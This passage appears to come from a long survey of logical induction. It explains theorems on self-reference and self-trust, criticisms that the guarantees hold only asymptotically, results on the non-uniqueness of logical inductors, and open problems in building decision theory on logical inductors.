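A computer can run the market, so a theory that can describe computer programs can also express claims about the market's prices. Let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". By the introspection theorem, the market gives ψₙ a probability close to 1 on day n if the price is inside that range by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by at least that margin. The margin and the probability's distance from 1 or 0 both shrink to zero as n grows.

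A trader can see the day's prices, so it can check whether ψₙ is true. It could buy ψₙ whenever ψₙ was true and its price was low, and collect $1 when the deductive process had recalculated that day's prices. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the price of φₙ is within the margin of a or b, so the market may give ψₙ an intermediate price there.

### A sentence about its own price

Self-referential sentences push the price into this gap. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a method of building sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves, supplies a sentence χₙ for each day n such that

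χₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p

Take p to be 0.80. The outcome of a trade on day n then depends on the price as follows.

| Price of χₙ on day n | χₙ is | Gain from buying a share | Gain from selling a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60¢ | true | 40¢ | −40¢ |
| 79¢ | true | 21¢ | −21¢ |
| 79.99¢ | true | 20.01¢ | −20.01¢ |
| 80¢ | false | −80¢ | 80¢ |
| 81¢ | false | −81¢ | 81¢ |

If the price were below 75 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on all of those days, and a trader could buy shares on them and gain at least 25 cents per share. If the price were above 85 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on all of those days, and a trader could sell shares and gain at least 85 cents per share. In both cases the trader waits for one share to resolve before trading the next. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so the price must approach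 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result paradox resistance, and it holds for every fraction p between 0 and 1.

A trader who bought at 79.99 cents and sold at 80 would win every day, but the continuity requirement rules out such an abrupt switch. If a trader switches over a narrower range of prices the next day, the algorithm sets the price more precisely.

A trader might also ignore the price and simply sell a share every time. This would work if the price were exactly 80 cents every day, because χₙ would then always be false. The price therefore has to keep landing on both sides of 80 cents, and in the right proportions. If it is just below 80 cents on 80% of days, someone who always buys gains, on average,

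0.8 × $0.20 − 0.2 × $0.80 = $0

and someone who always sells also breaks even. By the same theorem that covers calibration, the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%. No efficient rule for choosing days reveals a lasting bias either. The 80% is thus an ordinary probability for an event that is hard to predict, although the difficulty comes from the market itself. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can look up the exact price, and the probability of χₙ goes to 0 or 1.

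This is also how logical inductors avoid Campbell-Moore's result that a reasoner with such sentences cannot both obey the probability axioms and know its own probabilities. On any given day, a logical inductor does both only approximately, with errors that shrink over time but don't have to reach zero.

### Trust in later beliefs

To state what a market expects of its own future, Garrabrant and colleagues first define its expectation of an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long computation. On day n it is the average price of n sentences:

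Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")]

Let f(n) be a later day, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. (The time needed to calculate f(n) must be at most polynomial in f(n) itself.) Their theorem on expected future expectations is that, for an efficient list of quantities X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, the difference between these two numbers shrinks to zero:

Eₙ(Xₙ) and Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)")

In other words, what the market expects today is what it expects to expect later. The same holds for the probability of a sentence. Suppose φ costs 30 cents today, but the market expects its price on day f(n) to be 60 cents. A trader can buy φ for 30 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a contract that pays whatever φ costs on day f(n). On that day, the trader sells φ for exactly what it owes on the contract, so it keeps the 30-cent difference whatever the price is.

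Bayesians have a similar property. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will prove Miss Scarlet guilty should already think her guilty today. A logical inductor's beliefs, by contrast, can change through further thinking alone. The property is valuable in a reasoner that also learns, but not by itself, since a reasoner that never changed its mind, and knew this about itself, would have it too.

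**Self-trust** is a stronger property. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, then on that supposition it gives φ a probability of at least about p now:

Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p

Suppose the market gives a 10% probability to "φ will cost more than 95 cents on day f(n)", but only 6% to "φ is true and will cost more than 95 cents on day f(n)". Its probability for φ is then only 60%, conditional on that probability later exceeding 95%. A trader can buy one share in the second sentence for 6 cents and sell 0.95 of a share in the first for 9.5 cents, a gain of 3.5 cents. If φ costs 95 cents or less on day f(n), both sentences are false and the trader keeps the money. If φ costs more, the second sentence is now worth as much as φ itself, so the trader can sell its share for more than the 95 cents it owes on the first.

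The rough statement is false for some self-referential sentences. Let φₙ be "this sentence will cost less than 50 cents on day f(n)". If φₙ will cost 50 cents or more that day, it is false, so a sensible reasoner who supposes this gives it a probability near zero. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. Supposing that the later price of φₙ will be extremely close to 50 cents, a logical inductor gives φₙ a probability of roughly 50%. It generally trusts its later beliefs, except where it can predict that they will involve a paradox.

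### Gödel, Löb and Tarski

Trust in one's own reasoning has a troubled history in logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove that it is consistent. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can still come to believe something close to this. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, its day-n probability approaches 1 for the sentence

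"no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has f(n) symbols or fewer"

If the axioms are consistent, each of these sentences can be proved by checking finitely many short proofs. By provability induction, a logical inductor therefore learns to assign them probabilities near 1, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying them while they were underpriced.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive alone, since a program could assume that every theory is consistent until someone refutes it. But given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor also learns to assign high probability to "the nth theory is inconsistent" by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to have been found by then.

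The axioms of Peano arithmetic neither prove nor refute the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on the length of proofs. The claim's limiting probability is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, and logical induction does not require it to be high. The market can assign a probability close to 1 that each new search for a contradiction will fail, while assigning a lower probability that all of them will. Logical induction therefore does not satisfy Gaifman's demand that confirmed instances should lead to certainty in a general claim.

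Löb's theorem is a similar obstacle. If a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it already proves φ, so it cannot endorse its own proofs in general. The argument uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". The analogous sentence for a logical inductor replaces "provable" with "priced above p today". If φ is "1=2", L is then true exactly when its price is not above p, which makes it almost the same sentence as χₙ. L's price approaches p, while the price of "1=2" stays close to zero. Self-trust is still possible for a logical inductor because it is a claim about approximate probabilities, not a proof.

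Tarski's theorem, that no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, causes no conflict either. Formulas of arithmetic can define the market's prices, but the prices don't define truth, because undecidable sentences keep intermediate prices forever and a sentence like χₙ has an intermediate price on the day it describes.

Two other theories treat self-reference in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues proved that a coherent set of probabilities can include beliefs about itself. If the probability of φ is strictly between a and b, the claim that it is between a and b gets probability 1, but the reasoner may be unsure whether a probability is exactly a or very close to it. The reflective oracles that Wyeth and Hutter wanted to add to AIXI answer whether a machine will output 1 with a probability above p, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.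 Both theories, like logical induction, allow imprecision at the point where a paradox would arise and use a fixed-point theorem to show that consistent answers exist. Unlike those of logical induction, their guarantees hold exactly and at once. But neither theory can be carried out by a computer, and neither explains how a reasoner would arrive at such beliefs by thinking.

### How much one condition explains

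Garrabrant and colleagues argue that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" because so many properties follow from it. They compare it to Bayesian probability, which gets part of its support from the fact that its rules all follow from the demand to avoid a Dutch book. The argument has some force because the criterion contains no explicit requirement of calibration, simplicity, introspection or trust, which logicians and philosophers had asked for separately and for different reasons. Some reasonable demands in this field contradict each other, so it was not obvious that these could all be met at once.

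The proofs make this unity less surprising, however. The criterion requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit, which amounts to a separate condition for every such trader. The theorems largely describe failings that would let some trader make that profit. Some of the properties also had to be modified to follow from the criterion. Calibration became a proportion that keeps returning to the right value, and self-trust acquired a soft threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues allow "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm meets some of the demands.

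The theorems also prove only that the criterion implies these properties, not the converse, so a different criterion might imply them too. The properties don't determine what a reasoner should believe, either. They leave open a wide range of limiting probabilities for an undecidable sentence, and two logical inductors with the same axioms can disagree about it forever. For realism about rationality, the theorems are good evidence that an exact condition can unify much of what people want from beliefs about mathematics, but much weaker evidence that no other condition could.

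## The first criticisms: guarantees that hold only eventually, 2016 to 2021

Most early readers outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) welcomed logical induction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, recommended the work to anyone who had wondered how a Bayesian could be comfortable betting on Goldbach's conjecture. Yuan, on the mathematics blog the n-Category Café, hoped it would help explain the informal probability arguments that mathematicians use for and against hard conjectures. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cited a reviewer's favourable opinion of the work when it gave MIRI a grant in 2017.

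The physicist Matt Leifer, commenting on Aaronson's post, thought the theory solved a "pseudo problem". He read the Dutch book argument as requiring rational people to refuse only the bets that they believe are sure to lose. Mathematicians who don't know that a conjecture is provable can therefore bet against it without being irrational. Leifer accepted that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) would then hold only for people who believe that A and B exclude each other. His reading removes the demand for logical omniscience, but it doesn't explain how beliefs should change as someone thinks for longer, which is what Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to explain. Leifer doubted that any one account could apply to everyone, and he took logical induction to describe a structure that a rational agent's beliefs might have but don't need to have.

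In the comments under Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield asked what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. One of his examples was the Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had no settled view of it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture and found evidence that persuaded them both were true, though it had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture. Benson-Tilsen answered that if mathematicians follow some procedure for making such leaps, then presumably an efficient trader can follow it too, and a logical inductor's probabilities must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians'. This is correct, but the theory gives no estimate of how long it takes.

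### A machine that prints every text

In *Some Criticisms of the Logical Induction Paper*, a writer who gave his name as Rob complained mainly that the paper's guarantees have no time limit. Tarn Fletcher linked to the essay on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where several researchers replied. Rob accepted the theorems but thought that the criterion demands too little. He compared the algorithm to an "author-bot which generates all possible character strings in some arbitrary order". Such a bot will eventually print a great novel, but that is no reason to expect a readable page soon. The algorithm likewise works through a list of all efficient traders, and its guarantees depend on its eventually reaching each one.

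Vanessa Kosoy, who later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, which describe what happens as time or the amount of data grows without limit. Kosoy regarded logical induction as "an existence proof that certain (asymptotic!) desiderata can be satisfied", and compared it to a basic method in learning theory, which chooses the hypothesis from a fixed class that makes the fewest errors on the data. This method converges on the best hypothesis in the class if the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns its members can fit. Neural networks of a given size satisfy this condition. Finding the best network is intractable in general, so engineers used gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps and worked well although nobody had explained why. Kosoy expected logical induction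 to have efficient counterparts too, for some large and natural class of problems.

The parallel is weaker than it looks. The theorem about VC dimension lets one calculate how many examples are enough for a given dimension and required accuracy, whichever hypothesis is best. The logical induction criterion provides no comparable bound on the number of days.

Rob's central objection was that the criterion guarantees only pointwise convergence. Suppose a market has infinitely many flaws, each of which a different trader could exploit. Convergence is pointwise if each flaw eventually shrinks below one cent, and uniform if all of them have done so by some single day. On day n, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues uses only the first n traders, so infinitely many have had no effect on its prices. If the traders are listed in order of program length, one with a 100-bit program may not join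 until about day 2^100.

Rob illustrated the point by imagining the algorithm changed to stop adding traders after some finite number, but one far larger than the number of days anyone could wait. The changed algorithm no longer meets the criterion, but nobody would live to see its prices differ from the original's. Kosoy replied that it keeps its guarantees against every trader it does include. For example, the theorem that a logical inductor learns to believe a list of provable sentences needs just one trader for each list and each margin of error. Rob answered that the theorem covers infinitely many lists, and the changed algorithm would keep the guarantee for only finitely many of them. Both are right, so what the algorithm does in any actual lifetime depends on which traders it adds early, and the criterion doesn't constrain their order.

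Rob also compared two ways of finding a root of a function, a number at which its value is zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to improve each guess, while the other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both eventually come as close to the root as anyone likes, but Rob called the second "just trolling you". Kosoy pointed out that some procedure can obviously converge on a root, whereas it was not obvious that any reasoner could meet the logical induction criterion. This is a good defence of the existence proof, but it leaves open whether the criterion distinguishes a reasoner that works like Newton's method from one that works like trying every fraction.

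### Why nobody can compute a deadline

Alex Mennen argued in the same discussion that the problem extends beyond one slow algorithm. In Mennen's view, an asymptotic result is encouraging if methods that achieve such results usually also do well in finite time. But if mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm for a problem exists, a slow one gives little reason to hope for a practical solution. Mennen thought logical induction was in a similar position, except that an answer cannot be computed at all, because, as explained earlier, no program can calculate when the price of a provable sentence will be close to $1. Mennen's version of the proof assumes that a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day from which its price stays within 25 cents of its limit. A program could then calculate which sentences cost more than 50 cents on their assigned days. Those sentences would include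 every provable sentence and no refutable one, but no program can calculate such a set for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

This last claim follows from the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence G that is true exactly when the program leaves G out of S. If the program puts G in S, then G is false and a record of the program's run refutes it, so S contains a refutable sentence. If the program leaves G out, the same kind of record proves G, so S lacks a provable sentence.

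This argument assumes only that a computer can run the market and that its prices end up at $1 for provable sentences and $0 for refutable ones. Any other computable method that approaches coherent beliefs about arithmetic has the same limitation, so the argument is a poor reason to prefer a rival theory. It does give good reason to doubt that more research will produce the missing deadlines.

A logical inductor's probabilities can be useful long before they reach their limits, as when it assigns 10% to a claim about a distant digit of pi. Mennen acknowledged such results but pointed out that they too guarantee only that a pattern will hold eventually, with no more information about when. An efficient approximation might therefore compute each day's probabilities quickly but never get through enough days to make them accurate.

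Kosoy responded by focusing less on formal logic and more on forecasting a series of observations. Rob thought this did not help, because slow convergence matters at least as much to a forecaster. Kosoy's change of focus avoids Mennen's argument, since a forecaster does not have to separate provable sentences from refutable ones, but it does not avoid Rob's.

### Counting mistakes instead of dating them

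Sam Eisenstat, who also joined the discussion, thought that a single deadline for all traders was too much to ask of any reasoner. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true and nothing favours any of them. A sensible market prices each at about a tenth of a cent. Some trader on the list happens to have the true sentence written into its program, so it can buy shares in that sentence and multiply its money by 1,000. There are larger and harder groups of sentences for later days, so there is no day after which every trader's opportunities are small. Eisenstat concluded that a trader's profit need not count as a mistake by the market, because market prices can hardly be expected to reflect every fact that a trader's program might contain by luck.

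Eisenstat also thought that Rob undervalued guarantees against one trader at a time. A single efficient trader can look for incoherence in a growing set of sentences, search for proofs by many methods and check many statistical patterns, so a market that this trader can't exploit is safe from all of these strategies together.

Kosoy made a similar point about Bayesian reasoning. If two models make the same predictions for the first million observations, nobody can tell which is right before then. People also take longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one.

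What a theory can limit is a trader's total gain over all time. In the trading firm, trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b), the other traders can lose at most $2 between them, and the firm can gain at most $1. Therefore

2^(−k−b) × (the trader's gain) − 2 ≤ 1

so the trader's gain is at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $2, the limit is $12,288. *Logical Induction* does not state such a bound, but Eisenstat noted that its proofs need little addition to provide one. Kosoy gave a comparable inequality for a related forecaster, in which a gambler's gain is at most the total budget of all the gamblers divided by the weight of that gambler with a large enough budget.

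If a trader reinvests its gains, a limit on those gains also limits the market's mistakes. Suppose the tenth trader repeatedly spends half its money on a provable sentence priced at 95 cents or less, then waits for the proof. Each success increases its money by at least 2.6%. Starting with $2, it would exceed its limit after about 335 successes, so the market can make no more than about 335 mistakes of this kind. A trader with half the weight could profit from about 27 more mistakes. If each extra bit in a trader's program halves its weight, the limit on mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, as does the bound on a Bayesian's errors.

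This bound limits how many mistakes the market makes, but not when it makes them. The market might make all 335 in its first year, or the last one after a trillion years. The count also leaves out any underpriced sentences that appear while the trader is waiting for a proof. Kosoy called such bounds "completely analogous to standard guarantees in online learning", the study of learners that make one prediction after another. They suit online learning because a learner often cannot control when informative cases arrive. They are less reassuring to someone who has a fixed amount of time and wants to know whether to trust today's probabilities.

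The bound also depends heavily on a trader's place in the list. Under the bound, the hundredth trader could gain about 10^31 dollars on a budget of $2. Kosoy and Eisenstat both suggested giving simpler traders more weight, as Solomonoff induction does with programs. Rob was interested in this, but thought that any success would then be due to the ordering. His example was structural risk minimization, a method from learning theory that can be used to choose the degree of a polynomial when fitting data. It considers classes of functions in order of complexity and moves to a more complex class only if the better fit justifies it. Any order would work in the limit of infinite data, but a good order is essential when data is limited.

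Kosoy replied that the order of hypothesis classes in structural risk minimization also comes from outside the theory. The method works well on polynomials because people expect most functions in the real world to be fairly smooth, and a preference for simple traders would reflect the same kind of expectation. Logical induction is therefore no worse in this respect than related methods in learning theory, but all of them need something besides the criterion to perform well at finite times.

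Rob (IAFF User 240 on the forum) did not accept that the lack of uniform results was unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues had invented the idea of efficient traders and the goal of being safe from them. He argued that if only weak results can be proved in that framework, and the obvious stronger ones cannot be, it may be the wrong level at which to study the problem. He allowed that the criterion might serve as a check that any good reasoner should pass, but he also raised the possibility that a fast reasoner needs to commit some of the failures it forbids.

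Nobody in the exchange produced an example of such a failure, so this remained a suspicion. Eisenstat agreed with Rob that a practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like a logical inductor, mainly because finding the fixed point that sets the prices is so hard. None of this affects the existence proof, but the criticism weakens the hope that meeting the criterion is enough to show that a reasoner is any good within a given time.

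### Many logical inductors

One participant in the discussion hoped that logical induction had several equivalent definitions, or was unique in some way. Solomonoff induction is nearly unique, because the probabilities from any two choices of programming language differ by at most a constant factor. Kosoy had "no idea" whether different languages would also give similar logical inductors.

An early result showed how far two logical inductors can differ. Eisenstat had asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor, and *The Set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample. Let P be any logical inductor, and let φₙ be the sentence "P's price for φₙ on day n is below 50 cents". As with the self-referential sentences described earlier, P's price for φₙ approaches 50 cents. Let P′ be a second inductor, built from traders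 that have enough time to calculate P's prices. P′ eventually prices φₙ near $1 when it is true and near $0 when it is false. The average of the two prices is then about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader that buys when the average is near 75 cents and sells when it is near 25 gains about 25 cents each time, so the average fails the logical induction criterion.

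Two logical inductors can differ by about 50 percentage points on infinitely many sentences, on the days when they consider them, even though both meet the same criterion and every one of these sentences has a definite answer. Averaging their probabilities gives beliefs that are irrational by that criterion, whereas the average of two coherent sets of beliefs is always coherent.

Eisenstat then asked, in a comment on the post, whether the limits of logical inductors might form a set closed under averaging. A reply ruled this out for arbitrary weighted averages. Every logical inductor is computable, so there are only countably many of them, but two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages. The reply left open the case where the weights are computable.

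A weaker kind of uniqueness may still be possible. A universal inductor is a version of logical induction that assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits. As *What are Universal Inductors, Again?* explains, it can serve as a logical inductor for any chosen theory if the bits stand for sentences and one conditions on those that correspond to proved theorems. *Universal Inductors* poses the question of whether, for any two of them with limits P∞ and P′∞, there must be a constant ε greater than zero such that, for every finite string σ,

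P′∞(σ) > ε · P∞(σ)

If the answer is yes, the two inductors' limiting beliefs are within a constant factor of each other, as with two versions of Solomonoff induction. The post leaves the question open.

*Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors over Other Complexity Classes* calls the polynomial-time limit on traders "rather arbitrary", then proves that an ordinary logical inductor already contains one that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The contained inductor consists of the ordinary one's prices on a much sparser sequence of days. Since the time allowed to a trader depends on the number of the day, skipping days gives each trader far more time per step. To this extent, choosing a class of traders amounts to choosing how many days to skip. This is reassuring about the criterion's form, but it also means that whether a pattern is learned "on time" depends on an arbitrary choice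 of schedule.

### When the final beliefs fail the test

A stranger result appeared by April 2018 in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Diffractor proved that a trader could exploit a reasoner that holds the finished probabilities P∞ from the first day, without learning them. The proof works even though this reasoner does not count as a market under the original definition, because a computer cannot calculate P∞.

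The market can trade on sentences about a string of bits whose values the axioms leave open. The first m bits can form 2^m possible strings, whose prices must add up to $1, so at least one of them costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. The trader goes through the possible strings in order of length, spending $1 on shares of each and selling them the next day before buying the next. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back. But when it reaches the cheapest string of length 20, its dollar buys at least a million shares, which would be worth at least $1 million if that string were the true one. At length 30, they would be worth at least $1 billion. The trader therefore exploits the market, since it never risks more than $1 and its possible gains have no upper limit. This strategy fails against an ordinary logical inductor because the prices keep moving, so the trader cannot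 count on reselling at the price it paid.

So the coherent beliefs that a logical inductor approaches would fail the criterion if someone simply adopted them. Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong. In any one world, the trader is down a dollar most of the time. It is rich on paper only on the occasional day when it holds the right shares, which it sells the next day. To stop counting this as exploitation, Diffractor suggested requiring either that the worlds in which the trader gains without limit have a positive total probability, or that its wealth tend to infinity and not merely spike.

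Eisenstat replied that the second change would not help. A trader could buy one share in each of the claims "φ₁", "φ₁ and φ₂", "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃" and so on, choosing each new sentence so that the nth share costs at most 2^(−n) dollars. It would spend at most $1 in total and keep every share. If all the sentences are true, its wealth grows forever without any spikes. Eisenstat only sketched the argument, which needs extra care to keep the trader's orders continuous, but thought the missing steps were routine.

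When a reader called Diffractor's result troubling in 2021, Demski described it as puzzling but far from damning. He pointed out that logical inductors do satisfy the intuition that later beliefs are better, because they trust their future opinions more than their present ones. He also described a weaker criterion, under which traders exploit the market only if they actually make the money. Constant beliefs can meet this criterion, so it must differ from Diffractor's second proposal if Eisenstat's sketch is right.

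Demski saw no need to choose between the two criteria as the standard of rationality, because he thought they were equivalent for the methods that matter. He called a method universal if it meets a criterion for every deductive process, and said that any universal method that meets the weaker criterion also meets the original one. A method that works for only one deductive process may have the answers built in, which Demski compared to foreknowledge. He thought *Logical Induction* should have concentrated on universal methods from the start.

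If the theorem holds, two natural definitions pick out the same methods, which is the best evidence from this period that the criterion is not just one arbitrary choice among many. But Demski stated the theorem from memory, credited Eisenstat with most of the proof and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. On another occasion he said that the two criteria agree whenever a computer can calculate the beliefs, but added that this was only roughly what the theorem states. He later said that he had not written it up, and the proof still appears to be unpublished. People were still discussing Diffractor's result in August 2026.

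## From beliefs to decisions: what logical induction leaves unsettled, 2017 onwards

The criticisms so far concerned how well, or how soon, a logical inductor predicts, but an agent also has to act. Garrabrant and colleagues had said in 2016 that their algorithm was "not a decision-making algorithm", in the sense that it doesn't direct its own computation. In their 2017 account, they added that it was unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", claims about what would follow if some false sentence were true. Decisions depend on such claims because an agent that compares two options takes only one, so its belief about the other concerns something that never happens. If the agent is a computer program, its code may already determine which option it takes, making it logically impossible to take the other.

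### Beliefs about an action never taken

The obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to ask the inductor what each action would be worth and take the best one. Let Aₙ be the agent's action on day n and Uₙ the utility it receives. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a)

which is its expected utility on the supposition that it takes a. This rule is **logical inductor decision theory**. The agent can be unsure about Aₙ even if it knows its own code, because it has not yet worked out what the code will output.

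The rule can fail in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives one version of the faulty reasoning, in which the agent thinks that it always chooses the most money, so if it chose the $5, the $5 would have to be worth more than the $10, and therefore it should choose the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant explain how a program can reach this conclusion by valid logic. Their agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If Q had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of Q would then be true. The second half would also be true,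 because an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true in logic. So if Q is provable, it is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove Q itself, so an agent that searches long enough takes the $5.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) found the same failure in an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose the price of "the agent takes the $10" has fallen to 0.1 cents, and the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" to 0.099 cents. Both prices are close to zero, as they should be for false sentences. But the agent's conditional probability of getting nothing if it takes the $10 is the second price divided by the first, which is 99%. It therefore values the $10 at 10 cents and takes the $5.

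More experience does not necessarily correct this belief. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to hold such prices in place. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate. Its bets about the $10 are conditional on the agent taking it, so they become void when the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing and can repeat them the next day. Traders that value the $10 correctly can bet against it, but their bets become void too.

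In the comments on the post, cousin_it pointed out that agents with unlimited power to check proofs don't have this problem, and suspected that the approximation caused it. Eisenstat agreed that a logical inductor would choose correctly here if it respected the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. This works because the agent can prove what each bill is worth. But Garrabrant's example stands in for harder decisions, where the agent can't prove what an action leads to and has to generalize from experience.

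Another reader, William_S, proposed giving money to traders who bet that every action is possible. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the neglected action, so it isn't enough for the market to expect the agent to take it.

### Forced exploration

Garrabrant therefore considered an agent that forces itself to try everything. If the inductor gives either action a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it follows the usual rule. If ε is 1%, the agent takes the $10 whenever it is more than 99% sure that it won't. As with the self-referential sentences described earlier, the price of "the agent takes the $10" has to hover around 1%, and the agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred, on days the market can't predict. On those days, the rich trader's bets count. If it has been selling, for 1 cent,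 a conditional bet that pays $1 when the $10 bill proves to be worth $10, it loses 99 cents per bet each time the agent takes the $10, and it eventually runs out of money.

After that, the agent takes the $10 on about 99% of days and averages $9.95 a day. The loss is small here, but if one of the options destroyed $1 million, trying it 1% of the time would cost an average of $10,000 per decision.

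Garrabrant thought a different flaw was more serious. An agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because it is exploring, and the result can depend on which. For example, an agent might receive the bill it takes plus a bonus of $100 times the inductor's probability that it will take the $5.

| Probability given to taking the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
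|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 | $11 |
| 50% | $55 | $60 |
| 99% | $104 | $109 |

On any given day the probability is fixed, so taking the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5. The agent learns this by exploring, because the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore. The agent settles on the $10 and gets about $11 a day, while one that reliably took the $5 would get about $104. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy it.

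Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar case. Someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might benefit the guard, since the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but an applicant with a settled disposition to steal would not get the job. Data on unpredictable thefts is therefore misleading about the consequences of being disposed to steal.

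Researchers have proposed several repairs but have not yet solved the problem. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* favours letting an early stage of the inductor decide when to explore, since a predictor that has thought for longer should be able to anticipate that decision. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, lets the agent learn from what earlier agents did and what traders predicted, but admits that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", errors of the five-and-ten kind. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski called the problem "mostly settled", provided some mathematics worked out, but had not yet written up the formal results.

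### Choosing a policy before learning

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even when an agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents each time. She loses less on average by following the policy she would have chosen before looking at her card.

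In Garrabrant's version, the agent sees a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a powerful predictor doesn't see it. The agent again takes the $5 or the $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1, which averages $57.50. But an agent that decides after seeing the bit takes the $10 either way and averages $10. Before seeing the bit, it would want to commit to the better policy. An agent can therefore trust its later beliefs, as logical inductors do, without trusting its later choices.

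Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. A Bayesian can do this by going back to its starting probabilities, but a logical inductor has no suitable earlier beliefs to go back to, because its beliefs improve through computation and its early prices are crude. *Universal Inductors* was an attempt to recast logical induction for this purpose, and Garrabrant reported in 2017 that it had not worked.

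Demski and Garrabrant still listed both obstacles as open, along with how to act in a world that contains copies or good predictors of oneself. They added that an earlier self has to choose among policies, which far outnumber actions. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, the earlier self must compare over a million policies, though it has done less thinking than any later self.

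In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to give a logical inductor early beliefs that an agent could consult later. Suppose a reliable stranger who doesn't know the trillionth digit of pi decides to ask you for $10 if it is even, and to give you $100 if it is odd and you would have paid had it been even. The digit turns out to be even. If you had thought even and odd equally likely beforehand, you would have wanted to commit to paying, for an average gain of $45. But if the stranger had used the third digit, which is a 4, it would be foolish to pay. Diffractor proposes that the agent consult its early self, but allow it thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. The early self then has enough time to compute the third digit but not the trillionth.

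An ordinary logical inductor can't answer such questions one at a time, because each sentence's price may depend on any other's. Diffractor arranges the sentences like rooms in an infinite hotel, with longer sentences on higher floors. A trader may base its bets only on prices from the same or lower floors and the same or earlier days, so calculating any one price takes finitely many steps. Traders carry their money upwards and leave some on each floor, which keeps them within budget. Diffractor describes getting lost in "swamps of fiddly technical details" while trying to make the full decision procedure work. The series was to have ten parts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but its index lists only five.

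Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself. If the agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, they need only assume that its rewards depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent could choose everything at once. An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button on two occasions, with no memory of the first press, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red. To rule out such failures, their first theorem for this kind of agent relies on an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", and they go on to look for weaker ones. These results also use a fixed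 prior, which a logical inductor lacks.

### A rationality criterion for choices

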